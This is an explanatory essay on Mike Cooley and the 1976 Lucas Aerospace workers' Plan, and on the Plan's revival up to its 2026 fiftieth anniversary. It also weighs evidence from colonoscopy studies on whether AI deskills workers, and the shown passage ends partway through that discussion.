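# Mike Cooley's legacy in current debates on AI, automation and work

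## Who was Mike Cooley, and what was the Lucas Plan?

Mike Cooley (1934–2020) was an Irish design engineer and trade unionist who spent most of his working life in Britain. His reputation rests largely on the Lucas Plan, a set of proposals that shop stewards (union representatives elected by their fellow workers) at the British firm Lucas Aerospace published in January 1976. The firm was shedding jobs, and about half of its work was military. The stewards proposed about 150 other products that they thought society needed, including kidney machines, heat pumps and a bus that could run on rails. Management rejected the proposals. Cooley later wrote *Architect or Bee?*, a book about what new technology was doing to skilled work and what it might do instead.

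Cooley came from Tuam, in County Galway, where the Christian Brothers who taught him could not see why a clever boy would want to work with his hands. According to The Irish Times' *Mike Cooley obituary* (2020), they gave way and let him and two friends cross the road to the technical school once a week. He served an apprenticeship at the Tuam sugar factory, studied mechanical engineering in Bremen, worked for an engineering company in Zurich, and moved to London in 1957 to join the aircraft maker De Havilland. In 1962 he joined Lucas Aerospace. Palmer (2020), in *Mike Cooley obituary*, adds that he had a doctorate in computer-aided design, the technology that was then beginning to replace the drawing board. Cooley chaired the local branch of TASS, a union for technical staff, and Parkin (2020), in *Obituary*, records that he had once been president of its forerunner, the draughtsmen's union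 DATA. He knew both the shop floor and the drawing office from experience, and the gap between them became one of his main subjects.

### Redundancies and the Combine

Lucas Aerospace made precision parts and systems for aircraft, such as generators, fuel controls and de-icing gear. Its customers included the builders of Concorde and of several military jets. The firm had grown by taking over smaller companies in the late 1960s, when Harold Wilson's Labour government was encouraging mergers. It then began cutting jobs.

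Lucas Aerospace employed 18,000 people in 1970 and around 13,000 in 1974, according to *the Lucas Aerospace workers' campaign* (Elliott, 1977). David Elliott, an Open University lecturer, advised the stewards as a volunteer, so he was not neutral, but he was writing close to the events. *Looking forwards to the Lucas Plan* (Smith, 2026) gives 17,000, which fits only the early part of the period. The 80,000 in the Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee's *Corporate Plan* (1976) refers to the parent company, Lucas Industries, which also made car parts.

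The workforce belonged to thirteen unions, which made it easy to divide. Mick Cooney, one of the stewards, recalled decades later that the unions negotiated at different times and often undermined one another (Ridley, 2017, *Still a new trade unionism in the making?*). The stewards responded by forming the Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee, or the Combine, which brought together manual and office workers from every site. McLoughlin (2017), in *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry*, dates its first meetings to 1969 and counts thirteen sites, while Elliott dates its formation to 1972 and counts seventeen. Each site had one vote, and the Combine sent its decisions to the local committees as recommendations. It also published its own newspaper so that people in one plant could learn what was happening in the others. The company never recognised the Combine as a negotiating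 body, which later gave everyone who wanted to avoid dealing with it a reason to do so.

An early defeat changed the stewards' thinking. Cooley described it in his *Acceptance speech* for the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize. In 1972 the company announced that it would close an old London plant with about 1,500 workers. They occupied it and stopped equipment from leaving, but they asked only for the right to go on making the same products in the same way, and they could not see where that would lead. By the sixth weekend morale was so low that nobody stayed in the building, and the company sent in a demolition crew to take off the roof. In the arguments that followed, one worker asked why they could not use their skills on products that would help people rather than maim them.

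In November 1974 more than thirty Combine members met Tony Benn, the Labour industry secretary, to discuss the nationalisation of the aircraft industry. They wanted Lucas Aerospace included. According to the Combine member Brian Salisbury, whose account appears on MayDay Rooms' *Lucas Plan*, Benn told them he lacked the power to include it. Benn warned that more cuts in aerospace and military projects were likely, and suggested that they propose alternative products of their own. He wrote in his diary that the meeting was one of the most inspiring he had ever attended.

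Benn prompted the Plan, but the stewards had written to him before the meeting that their members could be building monorails. After the meeting, they relied less on the government. Many of them blamed Labour's merger policy of the 1960s for the redundancies, and they decided to write a complete plan themselves and bargain over it with the company.

### How the workers made the Plan

Workers first went round the firm's workshops and laboratories to find out what equipment and skills it had. Cooley said they had never before known what went on there. The Combine then wrote to 180 authorities, including professors, professional bodies and trade union headquarters, to ask what the workforce could do with its abilities. Three sent something useful. Cooley complained that the rest sent vague generalities and references to their own papers.

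The Combine asked its own members for ideas, first through discussions in all the factories and then with a questionnaire. Cooley recalled that sociologists had advised the stewards to word it so that filling it in would not change anyone's outlook. The stewards deliberately did the opposite, asking people to think as consumers as well as producers and to suggest things that they and their families would want to exist. People who preferred not to write could build a model or come and talk. Cooley said the ideas poured in within six weeks, though the whole Plan took much longer. Project teams worked on proposals at each site. The Combine circulated technical reviews of energy, transport and medical equipment, and asked community groups and possible customers what they needed.

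The stewards presented the plan to the press in January 1976 at a Fleet Street pub. It ran to five volumes of about 200 pages each, with a 53-page summary. Its roughly 150 ideas fell into six groups: medical equipment, transport, braking systems, energy conservation, work at sea, and remote-controlled machines for dangerous jobs such as firefighting and mining. The Combine said it wanted to protect its members' jobs if aerospace work shrank and to make sure that some of the new products would be useful to the community. It did not expect the firm to leave aerospace.

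Besides product proposals, the Plan contained an inventory of the firm's people and equipment and an analysis of markets, according to MayDay Rooms. Elliott estimates that roughly half of the proposed products could make a profit, while the rest met a need but would be unprofitable in ordinary accounting terms. The stewards feared that management would take the profitable products and drop the others, so they showed the company only an outline with twelve products. They chose products that several sites would have to make together, to stop the company from favouring one plant over the rest.

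The stewards had already tried this kind of argument at Hemel Hempstead in 1975, when the company wanted to stop making industrial ball screws, which control precise movements in machine tools. That would have eliminated 480 jobs. The stewards wrote a 40-page market study that forecast sales of £4 million by 1977–78 and blamed the poor results on slow management, pointing out that year-old orders had gone unacknowledged. Management, presumably also influenced by an overtime ban and the threat of a work-in, reversed its decision, and no jobs were lost.

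In the Plan, the Combine called for retraining both manual and office staff, and criticised the firm for taking on too few apprentices and making no attempt to employ women in technical jobs. If work ran short before the new products were ready, people would study instead of losing their jobs.

The Combine's most ambitious proposal was for integrated production teams, in which shop-floor workers and technical staff would develop products together on a more equal footing. This went against Taylorism, the management method that separates planning from execution and breaks work into prescribed, timed steps. Its founder, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop" and placed in a planning department. As an example of where Taylorism leads, Cooley cited an agreement on rest breaks at a highly automated European plant, which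 he did not name. Workers there had 32.4 minutes of rest, including 1.62 minutes for trips to the lavatory, 1.3 minutes to recover from fatigue, 65 seconds for sitting down after standing too long, and 32 seconds for monotony. Elliott saw that the teams would also run into trouble with British unions, which guarded the boundaries between trades and the pay differences that went with them. The Combine hoped that training would weaken some of those boundaries.

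### Three of the products

The heat pump was meant to heat houses cheaply. Heat pumps move heat from outside into a building, so they can deliver more heat than their fuel would give off in a boiler. The Combine's version ran on a gas-fuelled engine. Cooley claimed that it gave 2.8 times as much useful heat as burning the gas directly, and about twice as much as an electrically driven pump. He contrasted this with the pensioners who died of cold in a country that could build Concorde. Lucas said the product did not fit its range and would not be profitable. Cooley replied that the stewards had obtained a secret company report estimating that the European Community market would be worth £1 billion by 1986.

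The hybrid power pack was an engine for cars, coaches or trains. Cooley explained that an ordinary car engine is about four times bigger than it needs to be for cruising, because it has to get the car moving from rest. An electric motor pulls strongly from a standstill, so the Combine's design used a small petrol engine, running at constant speed, to charge batteries that drove an electric motor. Cooley said this saved 50 per cent of the energy and cut toxic emissions by 80 per cent. An MP gave the same figures in Parliament when asking the government to support the project (Hansard, 1978), but he was repeating the Combine's claim, which this does not independently confirm. The stewards also designed the power pack to be repaired, with bolted joints and larger bearings, so that it might last about twenty years.

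The road-rail vehicle was a bus that could also travel on railway lines. Steel wheels slip on slopes, so railway builders have to cut through hills and fill in valleys at great expense. Rubber tyres grip better, so a vehicle that ran on them, with small guide wheels to keep it on the rails, could climb a gradient of one in six and follow the natural slope of the land. Cooley had country branch lines in mind, and Elliott thought the idea especially valuable for poorer countries that could not afford conventional track. The workers collected money in the factories, bought an old coach, converted it at North East London Polytechnic and tested it on a line in Sussex. Then they drove it round the country to publicise the Plan.

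Cooley used its axle as an example of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words or rules. A stress analyst, Cooley's own job, would normally have calculated the thickness with long formulas, but the team asked a skilled worker instead. He said 35 millimetres, and they made it that thick. Cooley said it worked because the man had spent a lifetime making axles. The man could give the answer without being able to write down his reasoning. Cooley took the idea of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Michael Polanyi and drew the political conclusion that if sound design judgement exists on the shop floor, people without degrees can take part in deciding what to build. One axle is weak evidence for that, and a stress calculation might well have given the same figure, but the example shows what he wanted the integrated teams to do.

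### The company's answer, and Cooley's later career

In April 1976 management replied that Lucas Aerospace would stay with aerospace and defence, where it believed it was most efficient, and rejected any suggestion that aircraft, civil or military, had no social use. The company had some grounds for doubting that defence cuts would force it to diversify. McLoughlin notes that the government planned for the industry to lose only about 4 per cent of its jobs over five years. The company offered to discuss some of the ideas plant by plant, which the Combine saw as the old tactic of dealing with each site separately. The company later denied that it had rejected the whole Plan.

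Ministers gave little help. Benn had moved to another department by then, and his successors referred the stewards to the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, the umbrella body for their industry. Its leaders replied that its constitution had no provision for recognising combine committees. One minister, Les Huckfield, also had substantive objections. He thought moving from military to civil production would take about five years, that the firm would have to win new markets at high risk, and that new jobs at Lucas might come at the expense of workers already making similar goods elsewhere. The company never adopted the Plan, though former Combine members maintain that the campaign saved jobs.

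Lucas dismissed Cooley in 1980, according to Right Livelihood's *Mike Cooley*, though other accounts say 1981. The company alleged that he spent too much time on union business and on the concerns of society as a whole. He received the Right Livelihood Award in 1981, according to the foundation's own record, although History Workshop's *Conference at the 40th anniversary of the Lucas Plan* (2016) gives the year as 1982. The citation honoured his work on the theory and practice of "human-centred, socially useful production". He gave the prize money to the Combine.

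He then became director of technology at the Greater London Enterprise Board, which the Greater London Council had set up to create jobs. There he organised technology networks that connected community groups with universities and polytechnics. Together they developed products, particularly for disabled people, which small businesses and co-operatives could make. He also supported work on machine tools designed around their operators' skills.

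### *Architect or Bee?*

The title of Cooley's book *Architect or Bee?* comes from a passage in Karl Marx's *Capital*, which Hill quotes in a review of the book. Marx wrote that a bee builds cells that would put many an architect to shame, but that even the worst architect differs from the best bee by imagining the building before raising it. Marx was describing human labour in general, but Cooley used the comparison to present a choice. People can end up as bees, reacting to systems that someone else has specified for them, or they can become architects, who decide together what technology to develop and for what purpose. Taylor's planning department takes away from workers the planning that, for Marx, made their labour human. Cooley liked to point out that the builders of the medieval cathedrals had been their own architects.

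Cooley's wife, Shirley, compiled and edited Cooley (1980), *Architect or bee?: the human/technology relationship*, a 104-page paperback from Langley Technical Services in Slough. South End Press published an edition in 1982. Hogarth's edition (1987) was nearly twice as long as the original, with an introduction by the writer Anthony Barnett and a darker subtitle, *the human price of technology*. Spokesman Books reissued it with a foreword by Frances O'Grady, then general secretary of the Trades Union Congress. People usually date that reissue to 2016, but a bookseller's entry for it gives 11 December 2015 (Cooley, 2015).

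## Why did the Lucas Plan return, and what would a new one do?

In 2014 Smith's paper *Socially Useful Production* described the movement that had grown up around the Lucas Plan as largely forgotten. Smith, who studies technology policy at the University of Sussex, wrote it for a project on grassroots innovation at the STEPS Centre, a research centre there. The project also studied makerspaces, which are community workshops where people share digital machine tools. Smith thought they resembled the technology networks that Cooley had organised in London in the 1980s, and that it was worth asking how those networks had fared. He also told the story in a Guardian article, quoted by the STEPS Centre, where he conceded that "the world is different now" but thought the history could still shed light on who directs technology.

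Campaigners took up the Plan for its fortieth anniversary, with a conference in Birmingham on 26 November 2016. Former members of the Combine organised it with Breaking the Frame, a group that campaigns on the politics of technology. The announcement on the London blog Wembley Matters lists sixteen other organisers and sponsors, including the civil servants' union PCS, the university staff's union UCU, the Green Party, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Million Climate Jobs Campaign. The conference had five themes: the Plan and socially useful production, arms conversion, climate change, automation's threat to skills and livelihoods, and local economic planning.

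The advertised speakers included three former stewards, Phil Asquith, Brian Salisbury and Mick Cooney. Elliott was also listed, along with Hilary Wainwright, his co-author on a book about the Plan, and Dave King of Breaking the Frame. An earlier History Workshop announcement listed John McDonnell, then Labour's shadow chancellor, as "tbc", but he is not on the fuller list.

Ridley, a UCU member who attended the conference, reported Wainwright's argument that workers in the Combine shared their tacit knowledge with one another, instead of keeping it to themselves or letting the firm extract it and build it into machines. Ridley thought such knowledge had been social all along, and that the Plan's achievement was to bring intellectual and manual work back together. Wainwright's argument was the most direct link to automation in Ridley's account of the conference. The two trade union officials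 he mentions, Tony Kearns and Chris Baugh, both spoke about climate change.

The Plan came closest to national politics in 2018. On 10 February McDonnell told a Labour conference on ownership that the party should not recreate the old nationalised industries, whose management had often been "too distant, too bureaucratic". He wanted public firms to draw on their workers' experience. In *The new economics of Labour*, Wainwright saw a similarity to the Lucas workers' ideas, though McDonnell does not mention Lucas in the remarks she quotes. Later that year Steve Sprung's documentary about the Plan, which he had shown unfinished in Birmingham, premiered at the London Film Festival. The British Council gives its length as 212 minutes.

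That same year, Holtwell (2018) proposed in *Bringing Back The Lucas Plan* that tech workers take control of what their companies design, and closed with Cooley's choice between architects and bees. Holtwell objected mainly to social media, with its endless scrolling and red notification buttons, and mentioned AI only in passing. Holtwell also worried that a plan written by well-paid programmers would merely transfer control from shareholders to a "tech worker aristocracy". A new Lucas Plan would therefore have to include content moderators, warehouse workers and canteen staff.

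By 2024 the revival's focus had returned to arms manufacturing. The think tank Common Wealth published a report by Khem Rogaly that used the Lucas name and proposed converting part of Britain's arms industry to green manufacturing.

### Manchester, 2026

The fiftieth-anniversary conference took place in Manchester on Saturday 21 November 2026. In the announcement in INDEP's *Lucas Plan 50th Anniversary Celebration* (2026), Asquith and Salisbury asked people to help build a new movement and to work on an alternative plan for the whole of Britain, which is a much larger scope than one company. The organisers' three slogans called for climate jobs instead of bombs, a just and green transition, and "Human-centred technology, not AI-driven automation and deskilling".

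*The Lucas Plan 50 years on* (2026), a post on Elliott's blog Renew Extra Weekly, describes the day. Some of the surviving stewards spoke, and activists presented local projects in food, care, education, housing and energy. One session covered jobs and drilling in the North Sea. Food was prominent, with speakers from community-supported farms and a campaign for the right to grow. One participant, Charlie Clutterbuck, warned people who want to turn swords into ploughshares to be careful about the ploughshares, because the huge machines of industrial farming damage the soil. In the closing session someone said the aim was better bread, rather than a bigger slice of the cake or even ownership of the bakery.

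Elliott also lists a workshop on AI, alongside those on local planning, defence conversion and climate change, but doesn't report what was said in it. The organisers recorded the sessions and intended to put them online. He mentions AI again only in an afterword, where he quotes ChatGPT's fairly favourable assessment of the Plan and remarks that perhaps AI isn't always reactionary.

AI has been a minor but growing part of the revival. Automation was one of five themes in 2016, and by 2026 AI had its own slogan and workshop. King gives AI more weight than most. *This could be our moment!* (King, 2026) names AI, fascism and climate collapse as three threats to human survival, and connects the Lucas workers' resistance to Taylorism with AI today. But the most detailed proposal, Rogaly's, is about arms and climate.

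The Plan returned partly because of anniversaries, which both conferences marked. The people involved also give an economic reason. King argues that the Plan was one answer to the economic crisis of the 1970s, and that free markets and digital technology were the answer that won. He thinks that answer has stopped working since the crash of 2008. Holtwell had said much the same eight years earlier. This explains why the left went looking for abandoned alternatives, but it doesn't establish that the Plan would work.

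### Who would plan, who would pay and who could refuse

The proposals for a new Lucas Plan differ a good deal. Common Wealth's *A Lucas Plan for the Twenty First Century* (2024) proposes the most elaborate institutions. The government would set up a publicly owned company, Lucas Holdings, independent of the Ministry of Defence. The company would buy groups of neighbouring sites, such as a shipyard and an aerospace laboratory, and convert them. Workers and their unions would help govern it nationally and locally, and university researchers would help them draw up plans. The money would come from the existing budget for military equipment, which the ministry expects to total £288.6 billion in the years to 2033. Public bodies such as Great British Energy and Transport for London would buy the products.

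Under Rogaly's scheme, the present owners could not veto what a site made after they sold it, but ministers could, because they would supply the money and oversee the main customers. This is an improvement only if the government is willing to approve the products, and the government of the 1970s was not willing.

Rogaly interviewed 21 current and former arms workers and learned of four sites that already did some work for green industries. Almost all the interviewees wanted their firms to do more of it, but some saw it as a sideline that would support military production. Rogaly also cites a larger study in which only "a strong minority" of the industry's workers held such views. The claim that workers would welcome conversion is therefore too broad.

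A more basic objection came from an ally, Steven Schofield, who wrote the main report for a 1980s workers' campaign to bring civil work to the Barrow shipyard, which builds nuclear submarines. In *Peaceful alternatives to the military industrial complex* (Schofield, 2025), he argues that the Lucas model no longer fits the arms industry. Direct employment in arms has fallen from more than 400,000 in the early 1980s to about 134,000, and much of what remains is at a few highly specialised sites. Workers there combine systems such as nuclear reactors or flight controls into a single weapon, and he says no civil industry needs anything that complex. He would close those sites, cut military spending, and build new renewable energy factories where the displaced workers could use their skills. These factories could make nacelles, the housings that hold a wind turbine's gears and generator, which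 no company makes in Britain.

Schofield's point about specialisation seems right for a submarine yard but weaker for a supplier of parts such as Lucas Aerospace. The Lucas stewards started with a workforce, its machines and its knowledge of both. His alternative of closing the factory would break up the group that had done the planning, even if every member later found a job making turbines.

King wants a less centralised national network for socially useful production. In a passage that Elliott quotes, King describes it as drawing small local projects together into "a real economy providing basic needs". The people running those projects would do the planning. The funding proposal comes from Elliott, who thinks the Plan's basic idea still holds and that public money should move from defence equipment to things that schools, hospitals, care homes and council estates need, with local government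 paying for much of it. No single employer could stop such a network, but it could fail if lenders, councils or customers withheld their money.

London's technology networks had that experience in the 1980s. Smith recounts that they designed new controls that made refrigerators more efficient, but manufacturers resisted because they would have lost lucrative maintenance contracts. Many other prototypes looked saleable but needed more capital than the Greater London Enterprise Board had, and financial institutions either weren't interested or would not have the goods made in London. The backers of an electric bicycle came from abroad, including Germany and Italy. Staff at the energy network came to think that the technology to keep poor households warm already existed, but the political will to pay for it did not. In 1986 Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the Greater London Council,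 which had supported the networks. King's network would need a way to deal with each of these problems.

Ridley would begin in universities, where union branches would write alternative plans for their own institutions. They would use what staff and students know about good teaching, which he regards as tacit knowledge that official measurements can't capture. He would then extend the plans to whole towns and regions. Universities would fund their plans from existing income, spending less on expansion and impressive buildings and more on staff and teaching. Ridley was writing in 2017, when fees were mostly fixed at £9,000 and auditors considered the sector financially healthy, so there was money to redirect. University managers could refuse, as Lucas did, but a teaching plan needs no new factory or market, which removes two of the obstacles the stewards faced.

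### The former GKN factory

The Manchester organisers gave one working example in their announcement. They said workers occupying the former GKN car-parts plant in Italy were putting the Lucas ideas into practice by making cargo bikes and solar panels. This account dates from September 2026 and comes from people who admire the occupation.

Unlike the Lucas workers who occupied a London plant in 1972, the Italian workers have new products of their own to make, and because they hold the building they don't need a manager's permission to start. But occupying a factory doesn't provide working capital or customers. By the organisers' account, a workforce can start alternative production without its former employer. It is harder to earn a living that way, and the organisers' single sentence in a conference invitation can't show whether the workers could, because it gives no figures for output,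 sales or wages.

### Did the first Plan succeed?

People who want a new Lucas Plan disagree about what the old one achieved. Ridley reports that Combine members said in Birmingham that it had met both its aims. The company made nobody compulsorily redundant, and socially useful products came into being, some of them through a unit for alternative products that the former steward John Routley set up at Coventry Polytechnic. The organisers' announcement more cautiously called the Plan "instrumental in protecting jobs". Smith, writing in 2026, says that it failed to meet its authors' immediate aims, although its ideas lasted. Elliott says more bluntly that the workers tried to change management's plan, "and they failed".

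The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Elliott and Smith ask whether the company adopted the Plan, which it plainly didn't, while the Combine members ask whether people kept their jobs. Even if the members' claim is true, jobs may still have been lost, because a firm can shrink by paying people to leave or by not replacing them. Ridley gives neither dates nor numbers, and Holtwell notes that Lucas Aerospace later shed much of its workforce. Crediting the Plan with saving jobs would also require knowing what management would have cut without it. Hemel Hempstead remains the clearest case, but the stewards won that dispute before the Plan came out, so it is better evidence for their method of bargaining than for the Plan itself.

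The later spread of heat pumps and hybrid cars shows that the stewards chose well. People sometimes cite it as a vindication of the plan, but other companies developed those products for their own reasons.

Asquith's account of the campaign is also mixed. "We were defeated by our own," he said in Laura Flanders & Friends' *The Lucas Plan at 50*, an American programme from 2025, meaning the Labour government and the national union officials. Smith's 2014 history supports him, describing how union leaders used their influence in the Labour Party to isolate the Combine. Management first discussed the Plan with the stewards after three years, in a television studio. A reader who claimed to have worked in the Treasury's industrial policy division at the time commented under Schofield's article that staff there were forbidden to see the document. Nobody seems to have checked this, but it would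 be consistent with Asquith's account.

### Could a new one do better?

The company's right to decide what it made was enough to stop the original Plan, and British managers still have that right. Rogaly replies that arms factories are a special case because they depend on government orders. In the American programme, Rogaly described retooling them as a normal industrial practice that the government could simply decide on. This argument works for a shipyard but not for a company that sells little to the state, which includes most of the firms Holtwell had in mind. Holtwell suggests seats for workers on company boards, or workplace organisation strong enough to protect a Facebook programmer who refuses to make a button red. Such a refusal could keep a harmful feature out of a product but could not get a useful product made.

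Brian Padgett, who worked on the Technology Exchange, drew a different lesson. The Exchange, an offshoot of the London networks, matched designs with firms looking for new products and lasted until 2002. Padgett told Smith that the Plan's weakness was that it depended on one unsympathetic company, and that the designs should have gone to anyone who wanted them. Some might well have reached the market that way, but the jobs would have gone to the firms that took up the designs, and the Lucas workers had been trying to save their own jobs.

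Unions are also much weaker than they were. Smith describes how membership fell sharply in the recession of the early 1980s as unionised factories closed, while new laws restricted what unions could do. Salisbury says his son tells him that he is still living in the seventies and that workplaces are no longer unionised. "So it is difficult," he admits. In 2018 Wainwright hoped that local Labour branches and Momentum, the group that supported Jeremy Corbyn's leadership, could partly fill the gap. Her later argument, in the American programme, depends less on who leads a party. She says managers cannot make anything without people who understand the technology, so those people have power whether or not they use it. That is true, but the Combine existed because scattered workers had found a way to use that power together. A network of food growers and housing campaigners can bring new ideas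 and allies, but it can't carry out an inventory or ban overtime in a factory where its members don't work.

Renew Extra Weekly contrasts the Labour government of the 1970s, which was moving away from defence spending, with the present move towards rearmament. The threat of redundancy drove the Lucas workers to draw up their plan, and arms workers whose employers have full order books have less reason to do the same. Schofield, who supports conversion, calls its prospects bleak. He points out that Keir Starmer's government committed to spending 2.5 per cent of national income on the military, after cutting its planned extra investment in renewable energy from at least £25 billion to £5 billion.

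Rogaly (2024), in *The Lucas Plan showed the way to an alternative security strategy*, first questions whether this military spending makes people in Britain safer. Rogaly accepts that the country needs some arms production, but wants an independent review to separate what defends Britain from what projects its power abroad. Only the second kind would be open to conversion. Rogaly adds that military spending creates fewer jobs than the same money would in public services or in solar and wind energy. If so, ministers can't defend rearmament as a jobs programme. But a minister who wants submarines because they believe Russia is a threat would still need to know whether the review counted submarines as defence.

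## Does AI deskill workers in the way Cooley described?

The organisers of the Manchester conference blamed AI for deskilling, the loss of skill, judgement or control in a job. Cooley had made the same complaint about the computers of his day. In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) argued that computers were bringing Taylorism, which had already broken up skilled manual work, into engineering and architectural design offices.

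### From the lathe to the drawing board

Taylorism at first made office work more interesting, because managers took the thinking away from the shop floor and gave it to designers and planners. Cooley thought these office workers had been naive to believe that the same process would not reach their own jobs. The computing pioneer Charles Babbage had written in the nineteenth century that the division of labour works as well for mental operations as for mechanical ones. Once designers depended on expensive equipment, their employers would want it in constant use and would have a reason to time the people using it.

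Cooley's example was turning, the shaping of metal on a lathe. A skilled turner decides how to cut a part and then cuts it. With a numerically controlled machine tool, a programmer describes the cuts in advance in symbolic commands, which are put on a tape that drives the tool. Cooley saw this as an attempt to build the turner's intelligence into the machine. It also moves the planning to wherever the programmer works. The sociologist Earl Lundgren surveyed the larger metalworking shops in the late 1960s and saw a dramatic transfer of planning and control from the shop floor to the office, according to an essay by the historian David Noble that a blog reposted as *noble machine design* (2019). Most firms in the industry were smaller and found the machines hard to afford, so Lundgren's finding does not describe the whole trade.

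Cooley's main worry about the design office was the pace of work. A computer produces figures much faster than a designer can weigh them. He said the engineering union AUEW had found cases where the rate at which designers had to make decisions rose by about 1,900 per cent. He also cited experiments in which an engineer's efficiency at a screen fell by 30 to 40 per cent in the first hour and by 70 to 80 per cent in the second. These efficiency figures can't hold for design work in general, since designers routinely work at computers for more than two hours.

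HARNESS, a program for architects, stored ready-made parts of buildings. The architect could only choose how to arrange them, which Cooley compared to playing with a sophisticated Lego set. At a British Computer Society meeting, some local authority architects said that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years struggled to find ordinary design jobs, because employers thought the software had deskilled them. This account is second-hand and is evidence of what employers believed rather than what the architects could still do, though that belief alone could keep someone from being hired.

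Cooley also cited the control engineer Howard Rosenbrock, who warned that reducing design to a sequence of simple choices would allow people with less training and experience to do it. The article does not spell out the effect on bargaining power, but an employer who can choose from more people has less need to satisfy any one of them.

Enthusiasts for computer-aided design answered that the machine would do the dull parts and leave people free to be creative. Cooley replied that design does not divide neatly into dull and creative parts, because designers make judgements as they assemble the numbers, and nobody can say beforehand when creativity will be needed. He thought that splitting the two would repeat in the office what Taylor had done in the workshop. He did not claim to have shown that computers must have this effect, and he called for research into whether the fault lay in the method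 itself or only in its misuse.

### Who makes the argument about AI

King makes the most direct connection between the Lucas workers and AI. He sees their struggle against Taylorism continuing in AI's "automation of everything", and refers readers to a two-part essay, "Of cakes and bakeries", for the details. His complaint is wider than Cooley's because he also blames digital technology for helping companies move production to low-wage countries and for making insecure gig work possible. Both can hurt workers without deskilling them.

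In *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI*, Dan McQuillan, who wrote the book *Resisting AI*, calls for councils of workers and local people to challenge AI. He cites the Lucas Plan, from Lucas Aerospace, as an example of workers planning a move out of arms production. He wants the councils to begin with people's tacit understanding of how work really gets done, which sounds like Cooley, but he doesn't mention Cooley or argue that AI deskills people. He objects that AI makes jobs insecure, damages public services and uses enormous amounts of energy and water.

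Other critics argue that AI deskills people, but they draw on different sources. The computer scientist Cal Newport takes the idea from the American Marxist Harry Braverman, whose *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) came out before *Architect or Bee?*. In *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, Newport responded to a demonstration of AI programming, fearing that software development would shrink to the "ersatz management" of unruly digital agents. The journalist Brian Merchant starts from the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. Bateman and Merchant's podcast *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026) argues that bosses use AI as leverage to deskill and destabilise workers.

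The writer Cory Doctorow comes closest to Cooley, although he mentions neither Cooley nor the Lucas Plan in Lacy's interview *Cory Doctorow*. Doctorow calls people who choose a tool to help them "centaurs". A "reverse centaur" is someone an employer recruits to help a machine by doing whatever it cannot. He says automation tends to improve quality when workers lead it and to increase quantity when owners do. He also says that people who only oversee an AI system gradually lose the ability to catch its mistakes.

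These writers use "deskilling" for several harms. People may lose a skill because they stop using it, or never acquire it because a machine does the tasks they would have practised on. They may also keep the skill but lose control over their work because management has redesigned the job. Cooley was concerned mainly with the redesign of jobs, which he expected to lead to loss of practice. Researchers have mostly measured skill so far, because it is much easier to test than control.

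### Losing a skill through disuse

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics installed AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) used the clinics' records to compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

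Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about 21 per cent in relative terms. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

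A before-and-after comparison like this cannot show that the software caused the drop, because something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors who were more tired or rushed might well have missed more, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The study also had no comparison group of clinics without AI to show what would have happened anyway. The two clinics that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which could partly be an unusually good autumn followed by a more ordinary winter.

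With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. After adjustment, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of such software because they compared it with doctors whose unaided performance had already slipped. Relying too much on the software could explain why both figures were low, but so could haste or a change in the patients.

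It's also doubtful that the doctors had forgotten how to do anything, since they were still doing nearly half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues say that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in skill over so short a time. They say this to rule out the passage of time as an explanation, but it also counts against forgetting. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. A lapse of attention can harm a patient as much as a lack of skill, but it should be easier to reverse.

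A Norwegian trial gives some reason to think that deskilling does reverse. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. None of these differences was statistically significant.

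Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. The harm may therefore be temporary. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the two teams aren't rivals. The Norwegian trial wasn't randomised either. Every doctor went through the stages in the same order, and it could have missed a small loss of skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies the Polish study as the only direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI. The Norwegian trial should also count, and it suggests the opposite, so the case that AI makes experienced people forget their skills is still weak. However, both studies are about software that highlights spots on a screen while a doctor does everything else. Programmers who hand whole tasks to AI get much less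 practice than these doctors did, and might lose more skill.

### Never acquiring it

The detection rate of the seven less experienced doctors in Norway, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they used AI. After they stopped using it, the rate was 36.3 per cent, which was not clearly different from the starting rate once the researchers allowed for differences between the patients. The study therefore found no clear evidence that using AI had improved or weakened the doctors' own skills. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last stage, so the study could have missed a modest lasting effect. They had also gained over a year of experience by then, which makes it harder to tell what AI contributed.

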